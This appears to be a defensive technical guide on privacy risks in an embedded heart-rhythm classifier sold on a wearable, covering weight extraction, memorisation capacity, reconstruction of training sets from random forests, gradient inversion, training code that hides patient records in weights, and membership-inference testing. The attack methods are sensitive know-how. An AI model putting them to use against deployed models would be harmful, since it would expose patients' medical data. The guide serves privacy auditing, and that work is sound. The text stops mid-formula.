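An attacker learns more from the scores for all 10 rhythm classes than from the name of the winning class, so a maker might show only the name. A buyer with a probe may still be able to recover the scores. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that an 8-bit digit classifier on a 216 MHz microcontroller leaks its scores through electromagnetic signals.

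### Exact weights from queries

Cryptanalytic extraction can recover the weights of a ReLU network from its answers to queries alone. It relies on the fact that the network's output changes linearly with the input as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the slope changes abruptly.

The network f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 1) has one input and one hidden unit. Its output is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of this kink gives the ratio between the unit's bias and its input weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the output and input weights, 3 × 2. The attacker cannot tell this network from 1 × max(0, 6x − 3), but this doesn't matter because the two give the same output for every input.

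For a model with 256 inputs, the attacker moves along a line until a kink appears, then changes each input slightly on both sides of the kink to measure the slopes there. The differences between the two sides' slopes are proportional to the 256 weights of the unit that caused the kink. Each side takes one starting query and 256 altered ones, for a total of 514 queries per unit. The first layer of the example classifier has 128 units, so it would take at least 65,792 queries, or 7.6 days at one query every ten seconds. Finding the kinks and recovering the later layers would take additional queries.

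Qaiss and colleagues explain that these attacks work on fairly small or simple ReLU networks, such as ones whose layers get narrower, so the example classifier is a suitable target in size and shape. But the attacks also need high precision, typically 64-bit numbers, and the example classifier rounds its inputs and scores to 8 bits. A slight change to an input therefore often has no visible effect on the output, and the attacker can't measure the slopes.

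Any method that relies only on the model's answers also needs a minimum number of queries. The weights hold roughly 303,000 bits of information, using the earlier entropy test's estimate of about 7 bits per weight. If each answer consists of ten 8-bit scores, it carries at most 80 bits, so exact recovery needs at least about 3,800 queries. If each answer only names one of 10 classes, it carries at most 3.3 bits, and the minimum rises to about 91,000 queries.

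Physical measurements can get around these limits. Qaiss and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses an electromagnetic probe to see whether individual ReLUs are on or off. The timing attack on the fitness tracker similarly finds the point where a unit switches without measuring any slopes.

### Theft and privacy attacks

An attacker can steal a working model without recovering its exact weights. In the noise-free simulation, the copy made from 5,000 traces matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. The rounding that prevents the attacker from recovering the exact weights also makes small errors in them harmless. Even a partial recovery is useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, retrained the rest, and needed much less training data to match the original.

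A functional copy adds little to an attack on the patients' privacy. Anyone who made one by queries already had access to the original, whose answers are better evidence of whether a record was in the training set. The copy was trained on the attacker's signals, so it can hold information about the patients only if the original's answers revealed it. Attacks that examine a model's internal numbers need the real weights, or something very close to them.

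It is uncertain how closely a copy would match the original in leaking training data. Qaiss and colleagues tested their copies for accuracy and for use in fooling the original, but not for leakage. Errors in the last digit of each weight would probably leave most memorised detail in place. If the attacker has to retrain a layer, any patient information in that layer is probably lost.

Information about patients can leak even if an attacker can't recover the weights. Sanjaya and Mishra inferred membership in the training data from power traces without recovering any weights. The maker should therefore run the privacy tests with the full weights, which it already has, even when extraction looks difficult. An attacker with an imperfect copy is unlikely to learn more from it than the maker can from the original.

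## Estimating how much training data the weights can hold

Before running any privacy test, the maker can calculate how much information about its patients would fit in the weights. The example classifier has 43,328 weights of 8 bits each, or 346,624 bits in total. Each training record has 256 eight-bit readings, or 2,048 bits, so the 2,000 records total 4,096,000 bits. The weights could hold all of them only if the records were compressed nearly twelvefold and the network stored nothing else. Without compression, the weights could hold 169 complete records. A working classifier has room for fewer, because the same weights also store what it has learned about heart rhythms in general.

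### Memorisation and general learning

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unintended memorisation, which is the information a model holds about its particular training data, from generalisation, which is what it has learned about the process that produced the data. A language model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have stored the answer or learned to multiply, so the answer alone does not prove memorisation.

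They measure memorisation by compression. A model that gives a record the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a record the model finds likely has a short code. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general pattern:

memorised bits = log₂(p_model / p_reference),

or zero if the reference gives the record a higher probability. If the reference needs 600 bits to encode a text and the trained model needs 540, the trained model has memorised 60 bits about it.

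Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by using data with no general pattern. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of 64 symbols picked at random from a set of 2,048. Each symbol carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. Because no string helps to predict another, any saving in code length must come from memorisation. As they increased the number of strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. They took the highest value as the model's capacity.

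With 16-bit weights, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. The smallest model had 80,400 weights, less than twice as many as the example classifier. With 32-bit weights it memorised about 339,000 bits, or 4.2 bits per weight, equivalent to some 480 complete strings. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average across all sizes only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

### Why the estimates differ

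Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) got a lower figure of 2 bits per weight in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained transformers on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. Each person's facts, excluding the name, carry 47.6 bits. The models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

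The two figures differ mainly because Morris and colleagues count every symbol in a string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts and ignore the wording around them. Wording also takes up space, and Allen-Zhu and Li found slightly lower capacity when each biography kept the same sentences throughout training, which they attribute to the model memorising sentence structure.

Allen-Zhu and Li also quantised their trained models. Storing the weights in 8 bits cost almost no capacity, but 4-bit storage cut it from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. This supports using figures from 16-bit models for the 8-bit example classifier, although a model holding 3.6 bits per weight might lose more than one holding 2. (Whether attacks weaken by the same amount is a separate question.)

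A classifier learns to label inputs rather than reproduce them, so experiments with random labels are closer to the example. In *Memory 2*, Liu (2026) trained small fully connected networks to give random labels to random inputs. Two-layer networks stored 2.4 bits per weight and a purely linear model stored 1. In three-layer networks, capacity grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layers, while the number of weights grew much faster. Bits per weight may therefore fall in wider networks of this kind, but Liu's inputs had only 10 values each, compared with 256 in the example. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to labels and measured 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers.

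Applied to the example classifier, these figures give the following capacities:

| What the experiment counted | Bits per weight | Total bits in the example classifier | Bits per training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 156,000 | 78 |
| Random labels, two-layer networks (Liu) | 2.4 | 104,000 | 52 |
| Facts, 8-bit weights (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 87,000 | 43 |
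| Random labels, transformers (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 34,000 | 17 |
| Facts, 4-bit weights (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 30,000 | 15 |

### What fits in the example classifier

The highest estimate is 43,328 × 3.6, or about 156,000 bits. Shared equally among 2,000 patients, that is 78 bits each, less than 4% of a 2,048-bit record. The classifier can't hold the whole training set exactly, but it could hold 76 complete records if it stored nothing about the other patients. Heart signals compress well because each reading is close to the one before. If each reading adds only 3 bits of new information, a record needs 768 bits and about 203 records would fit.

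Revealing that a patient was in the training set takes much less information than reproducing the patient's record. Suppose the classifier gives a patient's correct rhythm a probability of 0.96 if the patient was in the training set, and 0.24 otherwise. The difference is log₂(0.96 / 0.24) = 2 bits. Morris and colleagues could not extract any training text from some language models, but a simple membership test on those models scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.66 and 0.71 on two other models, which had about 73 bits of capacity for each training text. This capacity is close to the 78 bits per record in the example, though scores for text may not carry over to heart signals.

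Each diagnosis label is one of 10 rhythms and takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to store, so all 2,000 labels take about 6,600 bits. The lowest capacity in the table is more than four times that, so the classifier could probably memorise every label, even if the labels were unrelated to the traces.

A model with enough capacity to memorise its training data may not do so. Song and Ye trained transformers on a form of arithmetic, and some of the smaller ones learned the general rule without first memorising the examples, although they had the capacity. These models could learn the rule faster than they could memorise the same amount of random data. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained small and large image classifiers on real and random labels. Networks of most widths could fit the real labels, but fitting random labels required wider networks as the training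 set grew. Perfect accuracy on the training records therefore doesn't prove that a small classifier has memorised them all.

Attri and Guth's results also give some support to counting capacity per weight. With random labels, the width needed grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images. The number of weights in such networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so the number of weights needed grew as about the 0.8th power, which is not far from proportional.

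The capacity figures are maxima from long training on artificial data, and a normally trained classifier probably memorises less. The true capacity could still be higher than these figures, because training may not find the weights that would store the most. The only firm upper limit is the 346,624 bits of storage. The label experiments don't limit what the weights retain about the 256 readings, because training adjusts the weights using both the readings and the labels. The calculation can therefore rule out a complete copy of the training set, but it can't show that any particular patient's data is safe.

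### Why models memorise rare records most

Models do not divide their capacity equally among training records. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on mostly English text, it most strongly memorised the texts with the rarest words. Of the 20 texts it memorised most strongly, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full when given a single symbol.

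Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why an accurate classifier may have to do this. Feldman's definition of memorisation concerns the label, not the content of the record:

label memorisation = P(correct label with the record in training) − P(correct label with the record left out).

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. If 95% of the models trained with a patient's record classify that patient's rhythm correctly, and 15% of the models trained without it do, the score is 0.8.

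The argument assumes that each class contains many distinct subgroups, a few common and most rare. Suppose a heart condition affects one person in 2,000. A training set of 2,000 patients will contain one such record on average, and the other records may not show how to label it. Memorising that record could help about 50 of every 100,000 customers. Another unusual record might come from a loose electrode, and memorising it would help nobody. The training algorithm can't distinguish the useful record from the useless one because each is a single odd example. If rare conditions like this one together affect a large enough share of patients, the most accurate strategy is to memorise both records.

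Feldman calculates how much the error rate rises when an algorithm does not fit records that are the only one from their subgroup. The example has 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are the only one from their subgroup. An algorithm that does not fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate. With 10 equally common classes, the best possible rate is about 15%.

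The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a clinician gives the wrong diagnosis to an ordinary trace, many similar traces with the right diagnosis contradict it, so the classifier need not memorise the mistake. But if the trace is the only one of its kind, there are no similar traces to contradict the diagnosis, and the classifier has to treat it like a correct label on a rare record.

This argument depends on how much the classifier can learn about one subgroup from another. Heart signals have a lot in common, so a classifier may learn to recognise some rare conditions from more common ones and need to memorise less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

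Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. Memorisation was much less important for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. The example classifier has only 200 records per class on average, so the maker should not expect it to memorise as little as a digit classifier.

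The strongest support comes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image helped the network recognise one test image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72% to 45%, but accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76% to 74%. Some of this effect comes from near-duplicates, which were common among the pairs with the strongest influence. However, more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and in most of those the images looked alike but did not come from the same series of photographs.

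The memorisation was mostly in the earlier layers. When Feldman and Zhang kept those layers fixed and retrained only the last one on random subsets, the number of images with a score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made almost no difference. For the same reason, a maker that wants to remove a patient's data can't rely on retraining only the last layer.

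The maker can estimate average label memorisation without training thousands of models. Feldman shows that this average, taken over possible training sets, equals the gap between accuracy on training records and accuracy on new ones. The digit classifier that Sanjaya and Mishra attacked had a gap of 8 percentage points. In the example classifier, the same gap would be equivalent to 160 fully memorised labels among 2,000 patients. This estimate doesn't show which patients are affected. It also misses records for which training changes the model's confidence but not its answer.

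### Patients with unusual conditions

Patients with rare conditions may therefore be the easiest to detect in a model, and detection can harm them more. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle et al., 2025) points out that a rare diagnosis makes a person easier to identify, even in data without names. An average over all 2,000 patients can hide a serious leak about a few of them, so the maker should also report results for small patient groups.

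In medical data, the amount of memorisation depends heavily on the type of model. For *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random halves of a patient population and tested whether including a patient changed the predictions for that patient's records. On tables of emergency-department data, they detected a change for 93.53% of training records with a random forest (a model made of many decision trees), 3.61% with a neural network and 0.77% with logistic regression, a simple linear model. Choosing an older, simpler method than a neural network therefore does not guarantee less memorisation. An attacker could not necessarily identify 93.53% of the patients, because comparing so many models lets the test detect small changes. Knolle and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that groups with few patients in the training data carry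 a disproportionate share of the membership risk.

Memorisation can harm patients even without an attacker. In simulations with heart traces, chest X-rays and health records, Knolle and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a new condition in a patient if the training set included that patient's records from before the condition appeared. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest, but it could affect any of the 2,000 patients if they later buy the wearable.

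Feldman and Zhang warn that methods that limit memorisation, possibly including model compression, reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. A maker that shrinks its model or changes its training to protect patients with rare conditions should therefore check that the classifier still recognises those conditions.

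## Checking for models that contain training records outright

The capacity estimates apply to neural networks. Some other types of model store training records by design, so anyone who reads the flash gets those records without any further attack. The maker should therefore check the model type before running any statistical test.

Such models suit microcontrollers because they are small and need little arithmetic. Slides from the FOSDEM software conference present emlearn, a library that converts models trained in Python into code for microcontrollers. It supports decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models, and needs as little as 2 kB of flash. emlearn's *Machine learning for microcontrollers and embedded systems* describes a project that fitted a random forest of 50 trees on an ATmega 328p, a basic 8-bit chip.

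### Nearest neighbours, support vectors and prototypes

A nearest-neighbour model keeps labelled training records and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Suppose a heart trace had only three readings, and the device held (12, 40, 15) with the label "normal" and (10, 55, 30) with the label "irregular". For a new trace of (11, 53, 28), the squared distances are 1 + 169 + 169 = 339 and 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the device reports an irregular rhythm. The bytes 10, 55 and 30 in the flash are one patient's trace. All 2,000 real traces would take 512,000 bytes, about twice the flash of the STM32F3, so a maker might keep only 500 of them, and the device would ship with those 500 patients' records in full.

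A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and keeps the training records that lie closest to it or on the wrong side. It scores a new input x as

score(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where the xᵢ are the kept records, yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the class, αᵢ is the record's importance, K measures similarity and b is a constant. Take two kept records, (3, 3) in the positive class and (1, 1) in the negative one, with α = 0.25 for both and b = −2. If K multiplies matching readings and adds the products, the input (4, 2) scores 0.25 × 18 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 1, which is positive. In this linear case the maker can merge the two records into a single pair of weights, 0.25 × (3, 3) − 0.25 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), and delete them. A curved boundary usually rules this out, so the device needs the records themselves. They tend to be the hardest patients to classify.

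Prototype models store typical examples of each class, often averages. If three patients have readings of 10, 12 and 17, their average is 13, and someone who knows the first two readings can work out the third as 3 × 13 − 10 − 12 = 17. An average over 200 patients, rounded to a whole number, reveals much less about any one of them, because one patient's reading would have to change by 200 to move the average by 1. But if only one patient has a rare rhythm, the prototype for that class is that patient's own trace. The maker should count how many patients went into each prototype.

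In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, treats supplying a nearest-neighbour model or support vector machine that contains personal data as a transfer of that data. By this standard, a maker that sells the wearable with 500 patients' traces inside transfers those patients' data to every customer.

Locking the flash helps because the records are much harder to extract from the model's outputs. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) knew of no way to extract them without access to the model's contents. A product that also displays the distance to the closest record would be an exception. Raising one input reading by 1 changes the squared distance by an amount that reveals the matching stored reading, as long as the same record stays closest.

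The maker can check for stored records in the same way as for known weights, by searching the firmware for the bytes of each training record. If the program rescales readings before storing them, the maker should rescale each record the same way before searching for its bytes.

### How the counts in a forest reveal its training data

A decision tree puts a record through a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the heart rate is above 90, and ends at a leaf that gives the class. A random forest combines the results of many trees. The tests contain no complete records, but scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also stores how many training records of each class reached each point in the tree. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues used these counts to rebuild whole training sets (*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, 2024).

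A small example, modelled on theirs, has two patients with a regular heart rhythm and two with an irregular one. The counts in the first tree show that neither patient with a regular rhythm has a pacemaker or high blood pressure. One patient with an irregular rhythm has a pacemaker, and the other has high blood pressure but no pacemaker. This tree does not test the blood pressure of the patient with the pacemaker. A second tree tests only blood pressure, and its counts show that exactly one patient with an irregular rhythm has high blood pressure. The patient with the pacemaker must therefore have normal blood pressure, so the attacker knows which of the four patients have a pacemaker and which have high blood pressure.

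With 100 trees, the attacker leaves this reasoning to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of rules. The unknowns are every attribute of every record and the leaf that each record reaches in each tree. Two rules do most of the work:

- The number of records of each class in a leaf must equal the count stored there.
- A record in a leaf must pass or fail every test on the way there as the path requires.

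The solver tries a value, works out what follows from it, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Some cases could take impractically long, but real forests contain so much overlapping information that the search is often quick.

Ferry and colleagues attacked forests trained on criminal records, census data or credit-card defaults. Each training set had 100 people, with 15 to 22 yes/no attributes per person. When every tree used all 100 records, the solver recovered every attribute from the deepest forests. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, this took two to three minutes on average.

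Most libraries instead train each tree on a bootstrap sample, made by drawing 100 times with replacement from the 100 records. Each record has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of being absent from a given tree's sample, and some records appear several times. The number of times each person contributes to a count is therefore unknown, so the solver searches for the most likely combination. It recovered about 90–95% of the data, which leaves roughly one or two wrong attributes per person. Random guessing already gets 74–79% right on the same data, so 90–95% overstates the attack's advantage. In a few settings, mostly with the largest forests, the solver found no solution within five hours.

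The method also works on larger training sets. Ferry and colleagues recovered all 1,500 criminal records in about two hours from a forest trained without bootstrap sampling. They found no link between a forest's accuracy on new data and the attack's success, so a small gap between accuracy on training records and on new ones is not evidence that a forest is safe from the attack.

Heart traces would be harder to rebuild than yes/no attributes. For a numerical reading, the solver finds only the interval between two test values. If the forest tests one reading against 40 and 52 but nothing in between, the attacker learns that a patient's value lies in that range and guesses the midpoint, 46. A forest may test many of the 256 readings only a few times, so the rebuilt trace could be very rough. A product that gives the forest a few summary values, such as heart rate and its variability, is easier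 to attack, and those values may themselves be sensitive.

### What the exported code keeps

The forest on a microcontroller is usually a converted copy, and conversion removes much of the information the attack needs. emlearn's *Tree-based models* describes majority voting, where each leaf holds only the number that identifies its class, and proportional voting, where each leaf holds the share of its training records in each class, rounded to between 3 and 8 bits. Proportional voting loses the counts, because a leaf with 3 of its 4 records in one class and a leaf with 6 of 8 both store 0.75. emlearn also stores identical leaves only once. Eloquent Arduino's *Decision Tree, Random Forest and XGBoost on Arduino* (2020) describes another converter, which writes the trees directly into the program and needs working memory only for one vote total per class.

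The published attack therefore can't run unchanged on this code. An attacker can still infer that at least one training record of the predicted class reached each leaf. Ferry and colleagues suggested adapting the attack to use only this information, but left that to future work. The thresholds also reveal a little about the training data, because scikit-learn normally sets them halfway between two neighbouring training values. A threshold of 49.5, for example, may mean that one patient had a value of 47 and another 52.

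The maker should use bootstrap sampling and majority voting if accuracy allows, then read the generated code to confirm that it contains no counts. A phone or edge board that runs the original Python model still has all the counts, as does any supplier who receives the file before conversion. Removing the counts doesn't prevent membership inference. In experiments by Knolle and colleagues, random forests showed far more memorisation than neural networks.

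### Forests with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a trained model, and a smaller epsilon means a stricter limit. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, attacked forests that choose their tests at random and add random noise to the counts in the leaves. Their solver looks for the dataset most likely to have produced the noisy counts. These are the shares of attributes it got wrong for forests of 10 trees, each five tests deep, trained on 100 people:

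| Epsilon | Census data | Criminal records | Credit-card defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 29% | 32% |
| 1 | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 18% |
| 30 | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 21% | 26% |

Gorgé and colleagues conclude that the only forests that fully resisted the attack were no more accurate than always predicting the most common class. But their detailed results include a few useful forests, mostly with 1 or 30 trees, that also gave the attacker no advantage.

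The results at epsilon 1 probably overstate the leak about individuals. The noise averages about 10 per count, but the counts themselves average less than 2, because 100 records are spread over 32 leaves and two classes. The attack still beats random guessing, but knowing how common each attribute is in the population would be enough to do that. At epsilon 5 the noise averages about 2, and the attack gets only 7% of the criminal-record attributes wrong, which is harder to explain by population frequencies alone. A maker that relies on differential privacy for a forest should run the attack as well as reporting epsilon.

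### Models that learn from their owner

Some models keep training on the owner's data after the device ships. That data may leak when the owner loses or sells the device, or when the device sends model updates to a server.

The most familiar case is face and voice enrolment, where the device typically turns a few samples into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares later samples with it. The template is a prototype model for one person, so averaging the samples doesn't hide whose they are. It may be enough for another system that uses the same method to recognise the owner, even though it isn't a photograph or recording.

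A wearable might instead retrain only the last layer of its network on the owner's heartbeats, which would change 320 weights in the example classifier. Because every unit leaves the factory with the same weights, anyone with a second unit can subtract the factory weights from the retrained ones, and the difference comes entirely from the owner's data.

Full training on a microcontroller is also possible. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (Ellis, 2026) describes training an image classifier with 20,595 weights on a board that costs 15 to 40 dollars. Training on three classes of about 30 pictures each took around nine minutes. Ellis presents local training as protecting privacy because the raw data never has to leave the device. But the board saves the pictures in labelled folders on a removable memory card, where the next owner could open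 them.

Wiping the card removes the pictures but may leave a trained model on the board, because Ellis's program first looks for weights on the card and, if it finds none, can use a copy compiled into the flash. The maker should provide a reset that deletes samples, templates and learned weights from everywhere the device stores them, and should check a unit's memory after a reset.

Federated learning creates a different risk, because many devices train a shared model by sending a server their weight changes or gradients instead of their data. Gradient inversion works back from these updates to the training records. When a gradient is computed from one record, the gradient of each weight in a first-layer unit is the unit's error value multiplied by the reading that enters through that weight, and the gradient of the unit's bias is the error value alone. If the readings are 3, 10 and 25 and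 the error value is 0.2, the device sends 0.6, 2 and 5 for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the readings exactly.

Real updates usually combine several records and training steps, so the attacker has to search for inputs that would produce a similar update. If the wearable trains only its last layer, an exact inversion recovers the 32 values that enter that layer, not the trace's 256 readings. Li, Ayache and Delingette point out in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) that attackers rarely see gradients outside federated training. A maker that ships a finished model and collects no updates can skip this test.

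### Records hidden on purpose

Someone can also deliberately put training records in a neural network. Song and colleagues considered a dishonest supplier of training code who never sees the data and can't communicate with the computer that runs the code. The supplier only has to wait until the model is public. If the model runs on a wearable, the supplier can get it by buying the device and reading its flash memory.

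The simplest method writes the training data into the least significant bits of the weights, which barely affect accuracy. The example classifier could hold 43,328 × 16 = 693,248 bits, or 338 complete patient records, if 16 bits of each 32-bit weight were used. Another method changes training so that the signs of the weights encode the bits of the data. Song and colleagues encoded data in the weights of a text classifier, which leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents without losing accuracy.

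They also found a method that works even if nobody can read the weights. The training code adds artificial inputs and encodes the secret data in their labels. The attacker later feeds the same inputs to the finished model and reads the data from its outputs. They recovered 17 complete training photographs from a model that classified faces by gender, which revealed one bit per output. With 10 classes, each output can carry 3 bits, so one 2,048-bit heart record would take 683 queries, or just under two hours at one query every ten seconds. The attacker would still have to reproduce the artificial inputs through the wearable's electrodes.

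Hiding only the fact that a record was in the training data takes far less space than hiding the record itself. Song and Shokri (2020), in *Robust Membership Encoding*, marked 10,000 records in a hospital dataset and later identified them with 97% precision, without reducing the model's accuracy on its normal task. A supplier could choose to mark only the patients with a particular disease. Much of the membership information survived the removal of 70% of the model's weights by a pruning method designed to preserve the marks.

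### Whether quantisation removes hidden records

Quantising 32-bit weights to 8 bits discards their lowest bits, along with any data hidden there. This gives no protection if the malicious code also does the quantising, because it could then hide data in the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight. That would store 43,328 bits, or 21 complete records, and change no weight by more than one quantisation step. Data stored in the signs of the weights should mostly survive quantisation, since rounding changes a sign only when the weight becomes zero.

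Li and colleagues hid compressed medical scans in a network and noted that the same approach could work for heart signals. Their method depends on exact bits, and Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, found that the quality of the recovered scans fell sharply after quantisation or pruning. Thellier and colleagues avoided exact bits by turning each image into 512 ordinary numbers, which they used as starting weights before training the network as usual. The numbers changed during training, but a decoder could still rebuild approximate images from them.

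A 30 MB network could hold up to 99 brain scans of 153 slices each in this way. Quantising the network to 8 or even 4 bits gradually made the images less clear, but they remained recoverable. In a test with 1,641 slices, their similarity to the originals was 83 out of 100 before any changes to the network and 68 after a round of further training. Thellier and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify a patient from the rebuilt scans.

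Data stored in exact weight values can survive quantisation almost as well. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, built a training library that copies scaled-down images into chosen weights and stops training from changing them. The rest of the network learns to work around these weights. After training, the recovered images were nearly identical to the originals, and the objects in them remained recognisable after 8-bit quantisation. If the hidden values lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and each quantisation step is 0.005, they can take 81 values, which preserves about 6 of the original 8 bits.

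Kim and colleagues filled at most 60% of a layer with training data. The same share of the example classifier's first layer would hold 76 complete heart traces, though a network this small might then lose too much accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' user study, 93.3% of participants did not notice the malicious code.

The maker can search for such copies more easily than others can because it has the original records. It can correlate each training trace with every run of 256 consecutive weights, which takes about 87 million comparisons and is feasible on an ordinary computer. First-layer weights may naturally resemble heartbeats, so the maker should repeat the search with traces held out of training. A training trace that matches much more closely than the held-out traces suggests a hidden copy. This test would catch readings stored in order, as in the attack by Kim and colleagues, but not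 the coded images of Thellier and colleagues.

Thellier and colleagues suggest reordering the network's units so that the attacker can't find the pieces. Swapping units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Reordering would help little in the example classifier, because each first-layer unit has 256 input weights and could hold a whole trace, which would move with the unit. If the maker finds a suspicious match, or can't establish what its training library does, it should train a new model from scratch with code it has checked.

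## Testing whether a record was in the training set

A neural network with no stored records can still reveal who was in its training set, because it tends to be more confident about records it has seen. A membership test measures how often an attacker could use that difference to identify a patient. The maker can run one in six steps:

1. Choose what the attacker sees: the winning label, all ten scores, the weights or a power trace. The maker has the weights, so it should use at least the ten scores at full precision.
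2. Set aside non-members from the same source. If the clinic supplied 4,000 patients, the maker trains on a random 2,000 and keeps the rest. All records from one patient must stay on the same side.
3. Train shadow models, which imitate the product's model on known data. Each trains on a random 2,000 of the 4,000 patients, so about half the models have seen any given patient. At one minute each, 256 models take just over four hours.
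4. Run the product's model on all 4,000 patients and give each a score that rises with the likelihood of membership.
5. Use the shadow models to set a threshold that wrongly flags, say, 1% of non-members.
6. Report the share of members above the threshold (the true-positive rate) next to the share of non-members above it (the false-positive rate).

With only 500 spare patients, each shadow model can train on 2,000 of the 2,500, so about 51 of the 256 models will not have seen a given patient. That is enough for a usable test, but the measured false-positive rate will be imprecise because 1% of the 500 non-members is only five people.

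### Scoring a record

The simplest score uses the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For a classifier the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and 0.24 gives 1.43. The tester flags every record with a loss below some threshold.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a loss threshold on an image classifier that was right for 92% of new photographs. The threshold correctly identified whether an image was in the training set 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attack should be most certain, it was right only 48% of the time. Easy images get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

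A better test asks whether the loss is low for that particular record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used one threshold for all records and that adjusting it for each record greatly improves them. The likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, LiRA, makes this adjustment with shadow models. For each patient, the tester collects p from the models that trained on the patient and from those that did not. The tester then converts each p to

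φ = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which roughly follows a bell curve, and fits one curve to each group. The score compares the heights of the two curves at the value φ that the product's model gives:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A value above 1 favours membership.

Suppose the product's model gives a patient's correct rhythm a probability of 0.90, so φ = 2.2. Across the shadow models, φ averages 3.2 with this patient in training and −1.2 without, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then about 200, which is strong evidence of membership. For a patient with an ordinary trace, the averages might be 3.2 and 2.9. If the model again gives a probability of 0.90, a loss threshold would treat the two patients alike, but the ratio is now 0.8, which is slight evidence against membership.

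On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold found practically none. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 27.6%. Scoring shifted and mirrored copies of each image as well as the original helped, because the models had trained on such copies. Scoring only the original images, LiRA found 5.6% of CIFAR-10 members. A maker that trains on time-shifted heart traces should therefore score the shifted traces too.

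An "offline" version of LiRA saves effort by training only shadow models that have not seen the candidate record. Carlini and colleagues found it only slightly weaker than the full version, but later tests showed a larger gap. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) identified 3.3% of CIFAR-10 members with the offline version and 10.3% with the full one. The maker knows all its candidates in advance, so it can use the full version with little extra effort.

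Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a cheaper successor, RMIA, which needs far fewer shadow models. It first measures how much more confident the product's model is about a record than the shadow models are on average:

r(x) = p_product(x) / p_average(x).

It then compares this ratio with the same ratio for many other records z from the population:

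score(x) = share of records z for which r(x) ≥ γ × r(z),

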